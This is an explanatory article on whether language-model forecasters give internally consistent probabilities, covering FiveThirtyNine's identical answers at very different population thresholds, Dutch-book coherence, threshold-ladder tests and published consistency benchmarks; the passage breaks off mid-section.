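# Internal consistency of language-model probability estimates: why a model can give the same answer for questions of very different scale

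## What happened when a forecasting program was asked about 1,000 and 100,000 people?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be used as a forecaster. A user asks about a future event, and the LLM forecaster answers with a probability, usually after searching the news. Its answers can look sensible individually but be inconsistent with one another, and a user can often notice this long before the outcomes are known.

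In September 2024 the writer Scott Alexander tried a new forecasting program, FiveThirtyNine. He asked for the probability that Próspera, a young special economic zone in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027, and the program gave 35%. He then asked whether it would have 100,000 residents in 2028, and the program gave 35% again. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Alexander judged the first answer reasonable enough and the second absurd. He had guessed in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) that about 400 people lived there and that the number might reach 1,200 by 2026. Starting from 400, the population would have to grow to 2.5 times its size to reach 1,000 and to 250 times its size to reach 100,000, with one extra year for the larger increase.

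The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced its forecasting program FiveThirtyNine on 8 September 2024. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes its fairly simple design. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o with no extra training for forecasting. A prompt told the model to behave like an AI with superhuman forecasting ability and led it through a fixed series of steps. The model wrote search queries, received news and opinion articles, and summarised the key facts. It then listed reasons for and against the event, weighed them, allowed for the negativity and sensationalism of news reports, and wrote down a tentative probability. After a sanity check, it gave one final number. Each question went through these steps separately, so the procedure never had the model compare its answer about 1,000 people with its answer about 100,000.

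Alexander had seen something similar seven months earlier. FutureSearch, a company that builds LLM forecasters, let him try its system, and he asked whether Próspera would have 10,000 residents on 1 January 2026. The system's answer was again 35%; he would have said about 5%. A company representative pointed out that a different wording gave a better result. When asked how many residents Próspera would have on that date, the system answered 600, with an 80% confidence interval from 100 to 2,000. That interval leaves only 20% for everything outside it, so the chance of 10,000 residents could be at most 20%, which is inconsistent with the first answer of 35%. Alexander also noticed that neither company's program had started with the town's current population.

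### What other users found

Other people soon tested FiveThirtyNine too. One user asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. The probability should not fall as the deadline moves later, because if Iran possesses a weapon at some time before 2030, it has also possessed one before 2040. Another reader wondered whether tighter regulation or a peace in the 2030s might explain the drop, but these might only lower the risk of Iran having a weapon during that decade. A second tester removed the remaining ambiguity by asking whether Iran would "ever" have possessed nuclear weapons by each date, and saw much the same pattern.

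The same tester asked the program for the probability that the men's 100-metre world record would fall below various times by 2030. The program gave a time below 7 seconds roughly ten times the probability of a time below 8 seconds, which is inconsistent because any time below 7 seconds is also below 8.

In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, readers asked about rival outcomes one by one and added up the answers.

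| Event | FiveThirtyNine's answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2024 US presidential election | Trump 53%, Harris 65% | 118% |
| Winner of the Premier League | Manchester City 75%, Liverpool 25%, Manchester United 5% | 105% |
| Formula 1 title | Verstappen 85%, Norris 25%, Leclerc 5%, Piastri 5% | 120% |
| Winner of the 2024 tennis tour finals | Sinner 60%, Alcaraz 25%, Djokovic 25% | 110% |

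The sports lists leave out other contenders, so the full totals would be even higher. Another reader got a 63% probability that Kamala Harris would be the next president, but only 58% that a woman would be.

Some of this happened because the program's searches for the Trump question still turned up articles from before July 2024, when Joe Biden was the Democratic candidate, and it went back to reasoning about a race against Biden. The answers also varied between runs. Three runs of the Trump question gave 53%, 55% and 47%, and four more runs of the question about Jannik Sinner in the 2024 tennis finals gave 72%, 35%, 75% and 60%. A five-point gap, like the one between Harris and "a woman", could therefore be random variation between runs. Alexander reports a single answer to each of his Próspera questions, and the answers that matched might have differed in a second run.

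Phan and colleagues acknowledged in their announcement that the program's probabilities were "not always completely consistent", and added that the same is true of prediction markets. A reader asked the developers of another LLM forecaster whether it obeyed the law of total probability, which here means that the chances of a complete list of rival outcomes must add up to 100%. They answered that it did not and that they had not tried very hard to make it do so. Its probabilities for a question and for the reverse of that question also generally did not add up to 100%.

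The rule about 7 and 8 seconds has no exceptions, so one violation shows that the program could give inconsistent forecasts. A handful of anecdotes is weaker evidence of how often it did, because people who look for absurd answers post the absurd ones. The same commenters also found good answers. FiveThirtyNine gave 100% for 2028 being a leap year and 1% for 2100, which is correct apart from the small allowance for calendar reform. When the tester who asked about running records reversed several of his questions, the percentages flipped as they should, to within about five points.

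The causes are even harder to infer from the outputs. Alexander suspected that the program was answering a familiar question instead of the one he typed. When asked whether Biden would still be president in October 2025, it discussed his age at length and gave 55%, although he had already left the race. The program may also have used 35% as something of a default. It gave that figure for Próspera at two sizes, for Iran, and, on one reader's third attempt, for the empty question "If P, then what is the probability that Q?" These explanations are guesses based on a few outputs from one system running on GPT-4o, which is now far from current. One commenter compared the exercise to jokes about six-fingered hands in AI-generated pictures, a fault that later image models rarely showed. Another replied that visible errors in a program's logic are a reason to trust it less when its logic is hidden.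 Both points are fair, but neither can replace a systematic test on newer models.

### The rules for a set of probabilities

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. Whether the event happens cannot, by itself, prove a forecast of 0.35 wrong. It is easier to find errors in several probabilities together, because a few rules connect them.

For a town of 400 people, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that the population on a fixed date will be below 1,000, a 25% chance that it will be from 1,000 to 9,999, and a 5% chance that it will be 10,000 or more. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so they form a partition and their probabilities must sum to one, as they do here. The Trump and Harris answers violate this rule because they sum to 118%, even without counting the chance that someone else wins.

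The simplest partition consists of an event and its complement, which is the event not happening. If the chance of fewer than 1,000 residents is 70%, the chance of at least 1,000 is 30%. Additivity means that when two events cannot both happen, the chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their chances. At least 1,000 residents means either the middle band or the top band, so its chance is 25% plus 5%, which is also 30%.

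Nested events are events of which one implies the next. A town with at least 10,000 residents on a given date has at least 1,000 on that date, so the larger threshold can never be the more probable one. In symbols, if *A* implies *B*, then

$$P(A) \le P(B).$$

In the example, 5% for 10,000 is safely below 30% for 1,000. The Iranian dates and the sprint times are nested in the same way, and there the program's answers ran in the wrong direction. (Alexander's two questions are a less tidy case. They name different years, and whether even a tie on a single date amounts to a contradiction takes some care to settle.)

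A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution, which divides a total of 100% among everything that might happen. The traditional argument for coherence is that a forecaster without it would consider a set of bets fair even though it is certain to lose money. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of two rival candidates, only one of whom can win. At those odds, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the first candidate wins, and the same is true for the second. If the forecaster buys both tickets for $1.20 and either candidate wins, the forecaster gets back one dollar and loses 20 cents. If a third candidate wins, the forecaster loses the whole $1.20. A bettor who relied on FiveThirtyNine's answers on Trump and Harris would have lost at least 18 cents on the same pair of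 tickets.

Coherence does not determine how fast a probability should fall as the threshold rises. A forecaster who gives 35% to 1,000 residents and 34% to 100,000 on the same date has broken no rule, but few people who knew that the town had 400 residents would defend those numbers. This fault is scope insensitivity: the forecast barely responds to the size of the quantity in the question. It is different from incoherence, which occurred in the election answers even though they involved no quantity. Judging a forecast insensitive also takes some knowledge of the world, in this case a rough idea of how quickly towns grow, while checking coherence does not.

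### How forecasts are scored

Once outcomes are known, forecasters usually check two further properties. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated.

The Brier score measures the error of each forecast. Code the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability *p*, square the difference, and average over all *N* questions:

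$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 35% scores 0.1225 if the event fails to happen and 0.4225 if it happens. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. If Próspera reaches neither of Alexander's thresholds, the two 35% answers will average 0.1225. A forecaster who said 35% for 1,000 residents and 1% for 100,000 would average about 0.061, half as much.

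A forecaster can be well calibrated while ignoring scale completely. For example, a forecaster might get 100 questions about whether a town's population reaches a threshold, with thresholds of every size. If the answer to 35 of them is yes, answering 35% every time gives perfect calibration, even without reading the thresholds. The Brier score would be 0.2275, but this would reveal the weakness only when compared with the score of someone who answered the same questions. Comparing scores across different sets of questions means little, because some sets are much easier than others.

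The makers of FiveThirtyNine led with a cruder measure, accuracy. They reported that the program was 87.7% accurate on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. Accuracy of this kind usually counts a forecast as right when it falls on the correct side of 50%, so a 35% forecast for a city of 100,000 would count as fully correct if the city never appeared.

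Even the claim that the program matched the crowd did not hold up well. Its Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that the program beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Testing on past questions also risks including ones whose answers are already in a model's training data. GPT-4o's training data supposedly ended in October 2023, but Astral Codex Ten reports that commenters found it had information about an earthquake that November. On a set of questions that all came later, FiveThirtyNine did substantially worse than the Metaculus average.

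### How accurate LLM forecasters are in 2026

LLM forecasters have improved greatly since then, and the best now roughly match professional forecasters on standard short-range questions. Metaculus runs live tournaments in which programs and a team of ten professionals answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best programs trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question on the site's scoring scale. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reached a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark; superforecasters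 are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that a four-month contest does not test forecasts over several years. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, maintains in *Not So Fast* that LLMs have not equalled them in its client work, though it admits that its sample is small. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI does as well as humans or better on traditional questions, but leaves open how well it handles conditional and long-term ones.

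All these contests grade answers against outcomes, so a program can do well in them without anyone having checked whether its answers are consistent with one another. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, one of the firms that build AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that these systems now understand that probabilities add to 100%. Alexander wrote about AI forecasters again in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but did not repeat his test of scale. He asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040 and compared one answer from each forecaster: 7% from FutureSearch's system, 8.8% from Preseen's, and 5 to 10% from a human superforecaster. FutureSearch's system suggested a follow-up question with a lower threshold, a 25% cut by 2035, but the article gives no answer to it.

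## Is the same answer at two scales a contradiction, and how can a test catch it?

The same probability for 1,000 residents and for 100,000 is not a contradiction in itself. For a single date, the rules of probability require only that "at least 100,000" be no more likely than "at least 1,000", and equal answers meet that requirement. They do have a consequence, though. If *N* is the number of residents on that date, additivity gives

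$$P(N \ge 1{,}000) = P(1{,}000 \le N < 100{,}000) + P(N \ge 100{,}000).$$

When both threshold probabilities are 35%, the middle term has to be zero. This means the town will either stay below 1,000 people or reach 100,000, with no chance of ending up at 5,000 or 40,000. This is a strange forecast for a town of 400, but it is a valid probability distribution, so the two answers are coherent.

The questions that Scott Alexander put to FiveThirtyNine were linked even more loosely, because one was about 2027 and the other about 2028. A town could in principle have 900 people in 2027 and 100,000 a year later, so the larger population does not strictly imply the smaller one. Even a higher probability for 100,000 would have broken no rule. The pair of answers is absurd because, given what people know about towns, a place with 100,000 residents in 2028 would almost certainly have had at least 1,000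 the year before. Nearly all of the 35% for 2027 would therefore have to come from futures in which the town reaches 100,000 within about a year.

Some researchers count a tie (the same probability at two thresholds) as an error. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) compares a claim with a more specific version and a more general one, and requires the probabilities to differ. It argues that the added statement clearly has some chance of being true, so adding it must change the probability. That is correct when the premise holds, but whether it holds depends on facts about the world, not on the rules of probability. Requiring different probabilities also penalises rounding, because a model that answers in whole percentages has to give the same answer for 0.4% and 0.1%.

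### Asking about the range in between

A third question can reveal a contradiction when a forecaster gives the same probability for two thresholds. Suppose the forecaster gives a 35% chance of at least 1,000 residents and a 35% chance of at least 100,000 on the same date. In a new session, it gives a 30% chance of between 1,000 and 99,999. Each estimate could be right on its own, but together they are incoherent, because the chance of at least 1,000 should equal the sum of the other two, which is 65%.

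A bettor can turn the gap into a certain profit with one-dollar tickets like those in the election example. The bettor buys the "at least 1,000" ticket from the forecaster for 35 cents, then sells the forecaster a ticket for the middle range at 30 cents and one for "at least 100,000" at 35 cents. The bettor has collected 65 cents and spent 35, and keeps the 30-cent difference whatever the number of residents turns out to be.

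| Residents on the date | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Profit, with the first 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0.30 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | $1 | $1 | $0.30 |
| 100,000 or more | $1 | $1 | $0.30 |

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for bets of this kind in LLM forecasts of stock returns. They measured each return in standard deviations of the stock's recent daily returns. In one example, a model gave a 0.4000 probability to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts add up to only 0.7833. This is the reverse of the error in the town example, so the bettor would buy the parts and sell the whole.

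Andrews and Sarkar also point out that adding questions to a set can increase the measured incoherence or leave it unchanged, but can never reduce it. Two tied answers alone give a bettor nothing to exploit, but adding a question about the range between them may. If the answer for that range is 0%, the tie is part of a consistent all-or-nothing forecast, though that forecast may not be sensible. If the answers are inconsistent, the test does not show which of them is wrong. Someone who knows the town will blame the 35% for 100,000, but can't infer that from the arithmetic alone.

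The interval question tests for incoherence, and a forecaster can pass it while ignoring scale. Answers of 36%, 35% and 34% for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 residents, with 1% for each of the two ranges between them, are coherent but barely change with size. A forecaster can also respond strongly to size and be incoherent, for example by answering 36%, 4% and 0.1% but giving 50% to the range from 1,000 to 9,999, when the other answers imply 32%. Andrews and Sarkar illustrate how little coherence guarantees with a forecaster who is coherent on any set of events but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

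### How fast should the probability fall?

A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to write down how likely different populations are. It is a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling and halving are equally large steps, and it suits quantities that grow by percentages. As an illustration, take a median of 700 residents and a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. This gives the town about a two-thirds chance of having between 260 and 1,900 people. The probability of reaching a threshold *T* is

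$$P(N \ge T) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln T - \ln 700}{1}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The threshold of 1,000 is 0.36 standard deviations above the median, which gives 36%. For 10,000 the distance is 2.66 standard deviations and the probability is 0.4%. For 100,000 it is 4.96, and the probability is about one in three million. An answer of 35% is therefore almost exactly right for 1,000 residents and about a million times too high for 100,000.

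The "one in three million" figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve leaves out rare surprises, such as a merger with a neighbouring city or a mistake in the official count. A careful forecaster would keep some probability for them. The standard deviation is also a guess, but if it is doubled, which widens the two-thirds range to roughly 95 to 5,200 people, the probability still falls steeply.

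| Threshold | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Forecaster who ignores scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 83% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 43% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 9% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003% | 0.7% | 35% |

The table is an example of a threshold ladder, a series of questions that differ only in the size of the threshold. Each threshold is a rung. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing LLM forecasters, recommends the same approach when the possible answers divide a numeric range. It advises the forecaster to choose a central estimate, put an explicit distribution around it and calculate each range's probability from that distribution, instead of assigning the probabilities by feel.

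A good forecaster would give some ties and near-ties. With the narrower distribution in the table, the chance of at least 10 residents is 99.999% and the chance of at least 20 is 99.98%, since both thresholds are far below any likely population. The chances of at least 100,000 and at least one million would both round to 0%. A tie is suspicious only when a substantial share of the plausible outcomes lies between the two thresholds.

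Near-ties also make sense when the outcome is all or nothing. Suppose a drug has a 35% chance of approval, and its maker will sell millions of doses if it is approved and none otherwise. The chance of selling at least 1,000 doses and the chance of selling at least 100,000 are then both about 35%. The same could be true of a town's population if a government were about to decide whether to move 200,000 people there. A forecaster who expects an all-or-nothing outcome should give almost no probability to the range between the two thresholds, and the interval question can test this.

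Deadlines work in a similar way. If a court will almost certainly announce its ruling next week, the chance of a ruling within one month is close to the chance within six. For an event that could come at any time with a constant risk, the probability should grow steadily with the time allowed. If the chance in one period is *p*, the chance over *k* periods is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that asks an LLM forecaster to consider several time spans for this reason. In its example, a forecaster who gives a company a 40% chance of bankruptcy within 12 months might give it 10% within three months, close to the 12% that a constant risk would imply.

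### The same weakness in people

Psychologists and economists knew about scope insensitivity long before LLMs, mainly from surveys of what people would pay for public goods. In the best-known survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* gives the groups' answers as $80, $78 and $88, respectively. It also describes a survey in which residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one.

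Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, explain such results as "valuation by prototype". People react to a typical member of the group, such as one bird covered in oil, and the strength of that reaction determines the amount they name, whatever the size of the group. People also tend to consider each thing separately, and someone given only the figure of 20,000 birds has no other number to compare it with.

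Economists have disputed how general the effect is. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson found more than 30 relevant tests with separate groups, in reply to critics who had claimed that few existed apart from those run by Exxon and by Kahneman. Giving the same answer at different scales is also harder to fault when the answer is an amount of money than when it is a probability. A person with $80 to spare for birds may give $80 whatever the number of birds, and arithmetic doesn't require 200,000 birds to be worth a hundred times as much as 2,000.

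The psychologist Barbara Mellers ran an experiment that is a closer parallel, described in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). In early 2012 it was unclear whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would survive. One group of forecasters estimated the probability that it would fall within three months, and a separate group estimated the probability for six months. Ordinary forecasters answered 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters answered 15% and 24%.

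If the risk were constant, a 15% chance in three months would become 28% in six, and 40% would become 64%. The superforecasters were fairly close to that pattern. The ordinary forecasters were far from it, although their two numbers are in the right order and break no rule. The Assad question was an extreme case. On the other questions that Mellers and colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters did respond to the time span, but less than they should have.

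Kahneman had predicted the insensitivity. He expected forecasters to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's survival, which is easier than estimating how likely it was to fall in a given number of months. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, sees the same substitution of an easier question in the bird surveys and in a third kind of mistake. Some people estimate the chance of a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and others estimate the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake that breaks a dam. The earthquake version can seem more likely because its detail makes a better story, even though the broader version includes every such flood. People who see only one version can't notice the mistake, and neither can an LLM forecaster that gets each question in a separate session, though this similarity doesn't show that the cause is the same.

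### Metaculus's test of forecasting programs

Metaculus's early tournaments for forecasting programs, or bots, already contained questions suited to such a test. Numeric questions required a rather complex interface, so Metaculus turned them into yes-or-no questions. For example, it asked whether US GDP growth would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%.

Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, reports the results for the third quarter of 2024, when 55 bots competed and ten professional forecasters served as a comparison. The test used groups of three linked questions. In one group, the questions concerned the total market value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September 2024:

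- A: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- B: Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- C: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

Event A happens exactly when either B or C happens, so the probabilities of B and C should add up to the probability of A. Liptay divided the sum by the probability of A, which should give 1. The average ratio was 1.02 for the professionals' median forecasts and 1.24 for the median of a team of the best bots. Most individual bots did considerably worse. A ratio of 1.24 means that if the team gave A 50%, its probabilities for B and C added up to 62%. A bot that answered 35% to all three questions would have a ratio of 2.

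The professionals' ratio was not exactly 1 even though, according to Liptay, each professional's own forecasts were consistent. This may be because the ratio was calculated from medians. The median forecasts for B and C can come from different people, so they need not add up to the median for A. Average forecasts would add up as long as each person's forecasts did.

The ratio directly measures incoherence, though Liptay presents it as a measure of scope sensitivity. A bot that gave 50% to A, 50% to B and 0% to C would score a perfect 1 without distinguishing $1.5 trillion from $2 trillion. A ratio above 1 can also have causes unrelated to size. The bot team tended to overestimate how likely events were. Events to which it gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. Suppose the right answers are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C, and a bot adds six points to each. Its ratio is then 62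 divided by 56, or 1.11, though it has responded fully to the thresholds. The result is good evidence that the bots of 2024 were inconsistent on threshold questions, but weaker evidence about how much they neglected scale.

Wilson and Bash report that in the first quarter of 2025 Metaculus added numeric questions, which required bots to submit a whole probability distribution. One distribution supplies the answer for every threshold, so those answers cannot contradict one another, though the distribution can still be much too wide or in the wrong place. The bots have also changed since 2024, and by the spring of 2026 a single Metaculus tournament had 173 of them. The ratio of 1.24 doesn't show how consistent these newer bots are.

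### A procedure for testing an LLM forecaster

A better test would measure incoherence and the response to scale separately, starting with a threshold ladder, which is a set of questions that differ only in the number. The questions should all name the same quantity, date and source for the outcome. For the town, suitable thresholds would be 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000, which are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and extend well beyond the plausible values in both directions. The test should use many ladders on different subjects, all chosen before seeing any answers.

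A test that compares only two or three scales can mislead. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how often 30 models preferred a long-term option when the prompt stated different time horizons. Claude models chose it 0 to 3% of the time at every horizon under ten years and 99% of the time at ten, and the paper concludes that they were applying a simple cutoff. A test at only one and five years would have suggested that the models ignored time, and a test at only one and ten years would have suggested that they responded to it smoothly. The study measured preferences, not forecasts, but tests of forecasts can mislead in the same way.

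Each question should go to the model in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar did this in their main experiment because, in ordinary use, questions come from different people and share no context. A model given all the questions at once can write a descending list of numbers, which shows that it can apply the rule but not that its separate forecasts follow it.

Answers from separate sessions may not be contradictory, because the rules of probability apply to forecasts made with the same information, and the question itself may be informative. People rarely ask whether a village will reach 100,000 residents, so a model that has no other information about a place might reasonably treat the number as a hint about its size. Searches in separate sessions may also turn up different articles. The tester can remove most of these differences by giving the model the same background in every session,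 including the current population.

The tester should also repeat each question, because the answers vary from run to run. FiveThirtyNine's four answers about Jannik Sinner ranged from 35% to 75%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the answers to every question varied that much, and the tester averaged four runs per rung, the difference between two rungs would have a standard error of about 13 points, so a gap of 20 points could be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about a hundred runs per rung. Most forecasters probably vary less, but the tester has to measure the variation to find out.

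From these averages, the tester can count reversals, where a higher threshold gets a higher probability. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) provides a useful way to allow for noise, developed for LLM agents' choices in moral scenarios of increasing severity. The tester adds up the sizes of the changes between neighbouring levels, then subtracts the size of the net change from the first level to the last. For forecasts of 40%, 22%, 28% and 10%, the changes are 18, 6 and 18 points, which total 42. The net change is 30 points, so the excess is 12. Without reversals, the excess would be zero.

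Random variation alone also produces some excess. If all *J* rungs had the same true probability and each average had a standard error of σ, the paper's formula would reduce to an expected excess of

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,(J-2).$$

With four rungs and a standard error of 2 points, the expected excess from noise alone is about 4.5 points, so an observed excess of 12 suggests a real reversal. If the standard error is 9 points, the expected excess rises to about 20, and an observed excess of 12 is not evidence of a reversal.

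The paper's final score does not count an excess within the noise as a reversal, so a model that answered 35% at every rung would get a perfect score. This is appropriate for a test of order, but the tester has to count ties separately and note whether each one falls in a part of the ladder where the probability ought to change. For every pair of neighbouring rungs, the tester should also ask for the probability of the range between them and compare it with the difference between the two threshold probabilities. If the two figures differ by more than the noise, the estimates are incoherent, even if the ladder itself looks orderly.

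The response to scale needs its own measure. A natural choice is the slope of the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds are better than percentage points here because a fall from 1% to 0.01% is a hundredfold change, yet it is less than one point. The tester fits a straight line,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_{10} T,$$

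and *b* is then the change in log-odds when the threshold becomes ten times larger. A forecaster who ignores scale has a slope of zero. One who gives 35% to 1,000 residents and 34% to 100,000 has a slope of −0.02. Between 1,000 and 10,000 residents, the illustrative distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a slope of about −5, and the wider one has a slope of about −2. The tester should ask for decimals and leave out rungs where the answer is 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite.

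The correct slope depends on how uncertain the quantity is, so no single rule sets it. A tester can get a benchmark from records of how similar quantities have changed in the past, or from the forecaster's own numerical estimate, requested in a separate session. For example, FutureSearch's 80% interval for the number of residents in Próspera was 100 to 2,000. A lognormal distribution with 10% of its probability below that interval and 10% above it puts the chance of 10,000 residents at about 0.4%, while the system's direct answer was 35%.

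## How can forecasts be checked before the outcome is known?

A tester can detect incoherent forecasts, which break the rules of probability, without waiting for the outcome. If a forecaster accepts bets at incoherent probabilities, a bettor can choose a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

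The theorem also guarantees that forecasters who follow the rules of probability are safe from a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three rules: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and additivity holds. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) explains that additivity follows from de Finetti's betting criterion, so he did not have to assume it.

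### Why the theorem holds

Flaminio states the theorem for a bookmaker who sets a price for each of *k* events. Call the price of event *i* *p<sub>i</sub>*, and let *o<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A bettor chooses a stake *s<sub>i</sub>* for each event. A negative stake means that the bettor sells the ticket instead of buying it. The bettor's total gain is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(o_i - p_i).$$

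A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes *G* positive for every combination of outcomes that could occur.

Coherent prices are safe. If they all come from one probability distribution, the average value of each *o<sub>i</sub>* under that distribution is *p<sub>i</sub>*, so *G* averages zero and cannot be positive in every case.

If probabilities are incoherent, a bettor who can trade at them as prices can profit whatever happens. Take the events "at least 1,000 residents" and "at least 100,000 residents" on the same date. Only three combinations are possible: neither happens (0, 0), only the smaller threshold is reached (1, 0), or both are (1, 1). On a graph, these points form a triangle, and the coherent pairs of probabilities are the points inside it or on its edges. A forecast of 30% for 1,000 residents and 35% for 100,000 lies outside. A straight line can always separate an outside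 point from the triangle, and the slope of that line gives the stakes of a winning bet. Here, with tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, the bettor buys one on 1,000 residents for 30 cents, sells one on 100,000 for 35 cents, and gains at least 5 cents whatever the population is. With more events, the triangle becomes a solid with flat faces, and the same argument applies.

To check whether forecasts are consistent with each other, a tester needs to know only which combinations of outcomes are possible, and that depends on how the questions are worded. This check is most useful for questions about the distant future, where waiting for the outcome is impractical. It also avoids the risk of leaked answers that comes with using past questions.

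The theorem does not measure how bad an inconsistency is. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 51% for its complement are incoherent, and so are forecasts of 50% and 90%. A practical test has to distinguish minor inconsistencies from serious ones.

### The first tests, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested AI systems whose answers people can't grade because they are too good or too hard to verify. They checked whether a model's answers were consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It was consistent most of the time, but in rare cases its estimate of a player's winning chances changed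 by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board, which should have made no difference.

For forecasting, they tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 questions in 1,220 variants. They ran each question several times and used the median answer. There were four checks:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** four wordings of the same question should get the same probability.
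- **Bayes' rule:** the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* should equal the chance of *B* times the chance of *A* given *B*, because both products are the chance that *A* and *B* both happen.
- **Monotonicity:** forecasts of a quantity that can only rise, or only fall, should move in that direction over time.

Each violation received a score from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

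| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity questions required forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities. One set was about the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A record time can only fall or stay the same, yet GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would be worse in a later year.

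The score for this check is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, a measure of how closely the order of the five forecasts matches the required order. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives a score of only 0.05, so a series has to be much more disordered than that to count as a strong violation. The score also penalises some ties. Forecasts of 9.58 seconds for the first four dates and 9.50 for the last break no rule, but their score is about 0.15.

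Random variation explained only a small part of the results. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, 6% of the sets showed strong violations, compared with about 30% when the wording changed. Both models often answered in multiples of 5%, but rounding could explain discrepancies of only about 0.05.

Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures were reading errors. It missed the word "not", or it interpreted the reversed question correctly but then gave the probability for the original one. GPT-4 handled negation correctly, which helps explain its much lower failure rate on the negation check. On Bayes' rule, the most complicated of the four checks, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

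### Generating thousands of related questions

Paleka and Tramèr continued this work with a larger group in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), automating most of the process. The group started with ordinary forecasting questions, which they called base questions and obtained in three ways.

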